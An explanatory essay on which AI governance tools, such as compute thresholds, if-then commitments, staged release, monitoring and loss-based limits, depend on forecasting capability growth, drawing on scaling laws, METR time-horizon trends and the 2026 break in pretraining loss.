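# Which AI governance tools depend on predictable capability growth

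## Scaling, surprise and the tools for governing AI

AI governance consists of the laws, official guidance and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies train them because training requires enormous resources.

Safeguards for frontier models take time to prepare, and the next model may be more capable than its developer expected, or capable in a different way. Some governance tools work only if someone forecasts a model's capabilities well enough beforehand, while others respond to what a model has already done. How accurate these forecasts can be depends on how developers build models and how steadily the models have improved so far.

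### How developers build a model, and how people use it

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

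Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text. Researchers take text the model has never seen, record the probability it assigned to each actual next token, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that assigns each a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so those two models have perplexities of 2 and about 1.1. Lower is better for both measures.

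The second stage is post-training. Its main method today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, lists what models learn at this stage, including how to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. He also points out that post-training does not affect pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss on the raw pretrained model.

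That gap has widened since late 2024, when post-training began to take up a much larger share of the work. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations), rose with each new GPT model until GPT-5, which probably broke the pattern. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

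Capability can keep growing after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these later gains by source. Some come from computation at the time of use, as when a model writes out its working at length before it answers. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Other gains come from the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Others come from special assets such as restricted data, and the paper cites work in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining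 compute. Developers who test a model before release can try to anticipate these gains, but they cannot foresee everything outsiders will build.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as compute, data and model size grow. The simplest form is a power law, loss = k × C^(−b), where C is training compute and k and b are constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller runs. Fuller versions add a minimum loss, because text is never fully predictable. With a scaling law, a developer can train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a more expensive model before paying to train it.

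Suppose b is 0.1 (an illustrative value, not a measured one) and today's loss is 1.00. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.1), or 0.93. Ten times the compute reduces the loss to 0.79, and halving today's loss takes 1,024 times the compute. If a developer's compute grows fourfold every year, the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.87, 0.76 and then 0.66. The yearly falls shrink from 0.13 to 0.11 to 0.10, even though compute grows at a constant rate. A forecaster who trusts the formula and expects compute to grow no faster than before should expect loss to fall more and more slowly.

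The formula takes compute as an input, so it does not predict how much a company will spend on compute next year. Better algorithms also shift the curve by reaching the same loss with less compute. Researchers often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. In the example above, a tenfold algorithmic gain would lower the loss from 1.00 to 0.79 with no additional hardware, but the formula does not predict when that gain would occur.

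Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it is harder to tell from loss which particular abilities a model will have. The forum comment *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, about the model OpenAI released in 2020, gives the example of a standard text collection on which a model scoring 0.80 bits per character is useful while one scoring 0.90 is largely useless. An observer could not have known this in advance from the two numbers alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made the same complaint when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

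Two models with equal loss can also differ a good deal in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of general ability. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, and so the same loss, the index still rose at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' closed models.

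### The length of the tasks that models complete

Because loss is such a poor guide to what a model can do, other researchers measure abilities directly. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and measures their "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

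The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

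From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and an exponential fitted the points much better than a straight line. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days. But it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or some 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. These estimates use different task sets and periods, so they do not form a clean sequence, but all the recent ones are well below seven months.

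A change of that size matters for planning. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires 2.6 doublings, which would take about eighteen months at the old pace and nine and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's original extrapolation, from March 2025, put the month-long horizon in 2030.

The long-run trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. METR (2026), in a note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of the method, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa listed the long-run slope among the numbers that mattered most. An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every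 variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A different weakness is that doublings are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

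The trend also applies to a particular kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. A chart of software tasks therefore does not show when a model will be able to help make a biological weapon.

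Three of four other measures that Epoch AI examined also show an acceleration, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The speed-up coincided with a move to heavier post-training and more computation at the time of use. The classic scaling laws do not cover these changes because they were fitted to pretraining.

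### The break in the loss trend in 2026

Pretraining loss moved on a quite different schedule. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight segments to the data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws had suggested a slowdown, for the reason shown in the worked example.

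Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. METR's time horizons kept doubling throughout those years. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress, and extrapolating that flat trend from 2025 would have missed the drop that followed.

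Researchers disagree about the cause of the break. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026) interprets it as OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, worries that the shape may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. The general capability indices did not change trend when loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), in Swedish, reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better results. On any of these accounts, growth has been partly regular, and its rate has changed without much warning.

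### The tools and who uses them

With this kind of growth, it matters whether a governance tool is foresight-dependent or surprise-tolerant. A foresight-dependent tool works only if someone forecasts the capability, timing or type of harm well enough. A surprise-tolerant tool relies on observed behaviour, so it can work even when the forecasts were wrong. Different actors are responsible for the tools in use or under discussion.

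Legislatures set compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Pachocki has proposed that companies use pretraining loss in a similar way. Legislatures also pass transparency rules, which require developers to disclose how they assess and manage risk. METR's *Notes* include a guide for laboratory staff to the main rules on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice.

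Regulators would run any system that required developers to get approval before starting a large training run. They are also the natural recipients of incident reports, in which developers describe serious failures and misuse of deployed models.

Companies hold most of the remaining tools because they have the models. Many have made if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help in making a biological weapon. They test models for such abilities after training, sometimes with help from outside evaluators or government institutes. Some use staged release, giving a model to progressively wider groups and deciding after each stage whether to continue. Once a model is in use, its developer can monitor what people do with it and, if something goes wrong, roll it back by withdrawing it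 or returning users to an earlier version. Rollback requires control of the model, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up on release.

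## What each governance tool has to predict

A governance tool depends on a forecast if someone must act on the forecast before anyone can check it, and if a wrong forecast would make the tool fail, with no later step to catch and correct the error. The tool can fail by letting a dangerous model through or by blocking a harmless one. A developer who guesses at a new model's abilities but tests them before deciding anything does not depend on the guess.

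One way to check whether a tool depends on predictable capability growth is to ask whether it would still work if AI progress differed from expectations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which proposes a framework for ministries, courts and regulators, starts from the premise that governance should stay usable whether progress slows, continues at about the current rate or speeds up substantially. A tool that depends on prediction fails in at least one of those cases. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls such policies "predict-then-act" and describes two ways they fail. The parties may be unable to agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they may trust a forecast too much and find that their plan fails when events differ from it.

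### Four forecasts

For governance, predicting AI progress involves at least four separate tasks, and being good at one doesn't help much with the others.

A capability forecast estimates what a model will be able to do, given its compute, data and training methods. Scaling laws help predict a model's loss but are much less useful for predicting particular abilities. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, which had much the same structure as earlier models but, at its larger size, could learn a new task from a few demonstrations.

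A timing forecast estimates when an ability will arrive, and it can be years off even when the forecaster is right that the ability will come. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, would resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25% of them, while previous models had solved 2%.

A harm forecast estimates what kinds of damage an ability will lead to. Knowing that a model will write excellent code does not tell us whether the harm will come from criminals, careless companies or many programs interacting. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for gains from extra computation at the time of use, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for them. They are much less hopeful about forecasting effects that appear only when AI is very widely used, which are difficult to measure even now. Some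 laws rely on harm forecasts. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk through negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores harms that spread unpredictably from one system to another.

A build-time forecast estimates how long a safeguard will take to put in place. It depends more on engineers, budgets and legislatures than on AI, and it matters mainly in combination with the timing forecast. If a security upgrade took nine months, AI time horizons would grow 2.4-fold during the work at the old pace of seven months per doubling, and 5.7-fold at the recent pace of 3.6 months. Some safeguards are also much harder to change than others once work has begun. David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology from the late 1970s, found that projects are costly to correct when they take long to complete,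 come in large units, need a lot of capital and rely on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists nuclear power and the US space shuttle among the cases. A new high-security data centre has the same traits, so it needs a better forecast than a content filter that a team can adjust in a week.

### The tools compared

The table describes each tool in its usual form. Variations can change the answer, sometimes completely.

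| Tool | Forecasts needed | When people decide | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Capability from planned inputs; kind of harm | Before training starts | Regulators allow a dangerous run or block a harmless one |
| Compute threshold | Capability at a given amount of compute | When lawmakers choose the number | Dangerous models fall below the line or harmless ones above it; the cost depends on the duty attached |
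| If-then commitment | Timing; build time; kind of harm, to choose the thresholds | When a test shows that a model has reached a threshold | The danger arrives before the safeguards, or no threshold covers it |
| Testing after training | Kind of harm, to choose the tests; abilities that outsiders may add later | After training, usually before release | Testers miss an ability they did not look for or could not bring out |
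| Staged release | Whether early users will run into the problems that later users would | Between stages | The developer widens access too soon, then halts or steps back if it still controls the model |
| Monitoring | Kind of harm, roughly, to know which signs to look for | Continuously after release | Misuse that looks ordinary goes unseen |
| Incident reporting | Kind of harm, roughly, to define an incident | After something has gone wrong | Events outside the definition go unreported |
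| Rollback | Size of the first harm; whether users can do without the model | After a warning or a harm | Withdrawal comes too late or causes disruption of its own |
| Transparency rules | Which facts will matter to regulators and the public | On a schedule or at release | Developers publish the wrong information until someone changes the rules |

Every tool in the table depends on some forecast. Even monitoring and incident reporting need a rough forecast of harms, because someone has to decide what to look for. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, notes that in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody foresaw the problem or had the means to measure it. The tools differ in how specific the forecast must be. Approval before training requires a fairly specific prediction about a model that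 does not yet exist, while a monitoring team can start with a list of things to watch for and add to it later.

### What surprise-tolerant tools assume instead

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar distinction during the debate over nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) contrasted anticipation with resilience, which he defined as the capacity to respond to unexpected difficulties after they occur. He favoured guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and countering the rest as they appeared, but conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond.

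Collingridge explained more exactly when responding afterwards works. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. He therefore preferred decisions that are easy to correct. As Croy quotes him, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake imposes only small costs, and they can remove those costs quickly and at little expense. Every surprise-tolerant tool for AI relies on versions of these conditions: that someone notices the harm, that the first harm is bearable, and that the developer can undo the deployment.

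Each of these assumptions can fail. People may not notice a harm that builds up without any single incident, for example when many companies rely on one model with a subtle flaw. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from users who run it on their own machines. The first harm may be too large to learn from. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is unworkable for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, since nobody would be left in a position to apply the lesson. Even a developer who fully controls a model may find it hard to withdraw once customers have built products and working practices around it, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

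### Three tools that are hard to place

A compute threshold seems clearly to depend on foresight, because it uses the size of a training run as a sign of danger, but crossing the same threshold can have very different consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Two of those would require a licence or monitoring for training at 10^25 FLOP, and another would make training illegal at that point.

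If forecasters were too pessimistic and models just above 10^25 FLOP are harmless, developers following the EU's rules will have spent money on unnecessary paperwork and testing, but the test results will give regulators a reason to raise the threshold. Under a ban, nobody trains those models, so nobody produces the evidence that the threshold was too low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. It justifies that limit with a forecast of what AI systems will do at higher levels of compute.

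A duty to notify still fails if dangerous models turn out to fall below the threshold, because the regulator won't hear about them. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but accept that a high one may be underinclusive and that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. A threshold that only triggers notification therefore works well when forecasts overestimated the danger, but when they underestimated it, another tool, such as testing, has to cover the models the threshold misses.

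If-then commitments depend on predicting lead time, the time between a warning and the moment a safeguard is needed. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer promises to tighten security and monitoring once its model can help novices make weapons of mass destruction. The developer can test for this ability, so it doesn't have to predict when the model will gain it, but it does have to predict whether the lead time will be longer than the time needed to build the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that one company's promise to halt development takes effect only after a model has passed the critical threshold, so a critically dangerous model could already exist without adequate safeguards. The assessment recommends a credible plan for pausing before that point, which would require the company to predict when a model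 will reach the threshold.

Staged release tolerates surprises because the developer can stop after any stage. But the last stage for an open-weight model is publishing the weights, which can't be undone. The proposed international agreement assumes that it is infeasible to keep people from using weights that are already public, and aims only to prevent large modifications through further training. A developer could learn a lot from earlier stages with restricted access, but the decision to publish still depends on a forecast of what outsiders will do with the model for as long as copies exist.

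### Trigger and consequence

In each of these cases, the tool's dependence on foresight changes with the consequence, even if the trigger stays the same. Sorting triggers into predicted and observed ones is therefore not enough. The dependence comes from the pairing of trigger and consequence: how much people still do not know when the consequence has to begin, and how hard the consequence, or the lack of one, is to reverse.

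The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including whether it "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer who wants to comply therefore has to predict, before or during training, what the finished model will be capable of, because testing it afterwards would be too late. The bill also provides for the supervised destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds anyway, which assumes that destroying it would still be possible.

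The pairing also suggests that a tool with a weak trigger should have light or reversible consequences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes this approach, using compute thresholds as an initial filter for scrutiny and some precautions, and capability thresholds as the key trigger for further safety measures. Heim and Koessler would allow compute alone to trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that developers can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

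Croy's criticism of Collingridge is also the best objection to this argument. Collingridge held that people can judge how controllable a technology is from the technology itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy replied that control costs money, and only a prediction that the mistakes will be severe enough can justify the expense. The same applies to pairing a trigger with a consequence. Monitoring followed by rollback works well when a chatbot starts giving bad tax advice, but it is useless when a model helps someone release a pathogen before anyone reads the logs. On this view, whether a tool can tolerate surprises depends on how severe and how fast the harm is, so calling any tool surprise-tolerant is already a forecast about that harm.

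I think the objection is largely right, but the pairing is still useful. A monitoring team needs an upper limit on how bad the first harm could be, which is a much less detailed prediction than what the harm will be or when it will come. Croy grants that less accuracy is enough if only some of the available options need to be easy to correct. The pairing determines which forecasts a tool needs, but whether anyone can make them depends on the harm. A rough limit is often available for ordinary misuse of today's models, but there is no agreed limit for the most capable future models, which is where the label "surprise-tolerant" is least secure.

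### Two divisions that look similar

Whether a governance tool relies on prediction or observation is a separate question from whether it acts before or after harm. Testing after training and staged release both operate before serious harm, and both rely on observation. A decision made after harm has begun can depend heavily on a forecast. Kolt and colleagues discuss pandemic lockdowns, which governments impose when some people are already ill. The case for an early lockdown depends on a prediction of how far the disease would spread without one.

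How strict a rule is doesn't determine whether it needs a forecast. A law against releasing any model that failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons would be very strict, but it would need no forecast of the model's capability because testers would already have the model. A law that gave developers a year to install safeguards after their model reached a capability threshold would be lenient, but it would work only if AI advanced slowly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year.

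## Compute thresholds and why they drift from capability

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger for regulating frontier models because developers can estimate it before spending any money, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the planned run. An Nvidia A100 AI chip is rated at 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 53,000 of these chips a week at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

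Heim and Koessler give other reasons for using compute thresholds. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can check a developer's compute figure without seeing its trade secrets. Developers gain little by using less compute to stay under a threshold, since with a given design and algorithm this produces a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the paperwork. Scaling laws connect compute to loss, and lower loss tends to come with greater ability. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute would all track danger better, but these are harder to measure, and tests and risk estimates come too late to serve as a first trigger.

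### The lines lawmakers drew

The main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese) gives 10^26 for the two best-known US state laws.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission, evaluates the model, manages systemic risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model against theft | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
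| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | The developer discloses how it assesses and manages risk | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer notifies the government of training, reports how it protects the model's weights and shares the results of adversarial tests | Issued October 2023, since revoked |
| Anthropic's proposal for US law | 10^25 FLOP | Duties for large developers that now start at 10^26 | Proposed June 2026 |

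Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals roughly twenty months of growth.

The Act presumes that a model above the European threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An explanatory recital in the Act counts the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The American executive order did not count computation used to generate synthetic data.

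### Deriving the drift

Let E stand for effective compute, C for training compute and A for the algorithmic gain, so that E = C × A. Suppose that some dangerous ability requires a fixed amount of effective compute, E*, and that algorithms improve by a factor g every year. After t years A equals g^t, so the training compute needed for that ability is

C = E* / g^t.

If g is 3, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the start takes 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and about 3.7 × 10^23 after three. Over those three years, the 53,000 chips in the earlier example fall to about 2,000. If developers use as little compute as they can to train models with that ability, a threshold that stays at 10^25 no longer covers those models from the first year on.

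Published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60, partly because researchers hold different things fixed. Estimates based on reaching the same pretraining loss leave out everything a model learns after pretraining, while estimates based on reaching the same test scores include it. Epoch AI takes the second approach. It uses its capabilities index and data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the rise in leading models' scores came from extra compute and how much from better software.

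The top of the range, a sixtyfold yearly fall, can hardly hold for long. After three years, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 4.6 × 10^19, which a single A100 could perform in under two days. But even moderate disagreement about g matters. A lawmaker who expects a threefold yearly fall and gets a tenfold one will have set the three-year figure 37 times too high. Revising the figure every year would limit the error to about 3.3-fold each time. Frequent review therefore reduces how much lawmakers have to foresee, but it means the rules keep changing.

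### Two reasons to move the number, in opposite directions

A compute threshold has to fall each year to track the same level of ability, because training is becoming more efficient, but it has to rise to cover a similar number of developers, because training runs are growing. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP would have to reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years to cover a similar number of developers, or drop to 3.7 × 10^23 to track the same ability. The two numbers differ by a factor of 1,728, which is the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute compounded over three years.

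The right compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models that could help with biological weapons should track a fixed level of ability, because a pathogen doesn't become less deadly when better models appear. That threshold should fall over time. The EU's definition instead implies a rising threshold, because it refers to "the most advanced models", and a model that was remarkable in 2024 is ordinary now.

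Heim and Koessler give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that the covered models pose little risk is a reason to raise it. So is cheaper training, which brings smaller firms into scope and so makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. The right level also depends on how well society can adapt, because a model with a given ability is less dangerous once hospitals, software companies and governments have prepared for that ability.

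### What the count leaves out

If algorithmic progress in pretraining were the only problem, officials could manage it by updating the compute threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI, in an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, argues that scheduled updates are no longer enough, because developers have changed how they produce capable models and nobody understands well how much capability each new method adds per operation.

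Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. OpenAI probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. That training, along with more computation per answer, raised the score from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. The article estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for further pretraining would have made almost no difference.

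Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses a tenth as much compute for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold, even though the model is far more capable than it would be without reasoning training. A rule that adds the two amounts counts a FLOP of pretraining the same as a FLOP of reasoning training. Reasoning compute was also growing about tenfold every three to five months when the article appeared. That pace could not last, but it was fast enough to turn a small share of the total into a large one within a year.

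This undoes part of the original case for compute thresholds. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws covered only pretraining and fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute used, with 14% the largest ordinary case they knew of. Both reasons were sensible at the time. But they also estimated that improvements after pretraining could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so the pretraining count already understated capability considerably.

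Other methods shift compute to work that thresholds don't count. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that current rules typically count only the student's run. They also leave out the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, a stronger model generated the data, which took about a quarter of the pretraining budget.

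Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses while answering, which varies from user to user. Two customers can run the same model with very different budgets and get different abilities from it, even before either adds tools. A regulator could therefore have an exact count of training operations and still not know what the model can do when someone pays for it to spend a day on an answer.

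The clearest sign that compute thresholds have drifted from capability came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less, including models that had pushed the frontier forward. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported California's threshold as a starting point, and has proposed cutting it to 10^25. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, the change would probably bring in more of its own models than of theirs.

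backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov draws attention to the word "most", since Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. In that case, the American threshold would cover the company's strongest systems but miss strong ones a step behind. backslashN is more worried about treaties. Many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, on the assumption that a dangerous model needs one. If a near-frontier model takes well under 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters become a concern sooner than those proposals allow for.

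### The defence of compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because they want to use compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler describe, and to let evaluations determine the safeguards. A 2025 expert report on frontier AI, commissioned by California's governor, similarly found that compute was the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, but that for most purposes it was better combined with other measures.

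A compute threshold used as a filter only has to be low enough that the worrying models exceed it. Epoch AI and its co-authors think thresholds can still do this, since the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan is less sure and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the developer's most important resource, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

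These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a company's total spending and the other a single run. If both are right, the natural measure is the compute that a developer uses for research and training in a year. That would fit the article's suggestion that governments could regulate organisations instead of individual models. The drawback is that regulators could use a yearly total to decide which companies to watch, but not which of their models to test.

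Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Union update its compute threshold, and the accompanying benchmarks and indicators, as technology develops, without passing a new law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study advising the Commission's Joint Research Centre on these updates, recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It recommends against using the threshold to track a fixed level of capability, which becomes harder as algorithms improve. It also proposes regular reviews and counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Developers would notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, well before there is a model to test.

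A filter based on rank requires much less foresight than one based on ability. The regulator doesn't have to estimate g, because better algorithms don't affect who uses the most compute. Instead, the regulator needs up-to-date information about everyone's training runs and has to assume that the models trained with the most compute are also the most able. Reinforcement learning and distillation weaken that assumption. Ranking also doesn't show whether the twenty-first model is dangerous, and it could be if the top twenty all are. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such advice ages quickly, and say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

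### Pretraining loss as a successor

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, and therefore pretraining loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they would not cross the first until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

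A limit on pretraining loss avoids one source of drift. In the formula above, loss depends on effective compute, E, so limiting loss limits E without requiring an estimate of g. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute threshold becomes three times too lenient, while a loss limit needs no adjustment. This is why a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, while doubting that it is exactly the right one.

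机器之心 reports Pachocki's view that a model's text-prediction loss sums up its broad ability in one number and, unlike ordinary tests, does not saturate, because a model can always predict text slightly better. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Someone still has to decide which loss is dangerous. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels Pachocki gave. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not name them. The first three levels come from looking back at finished models, but the last range is the kind of forecast that has been hardest to make.

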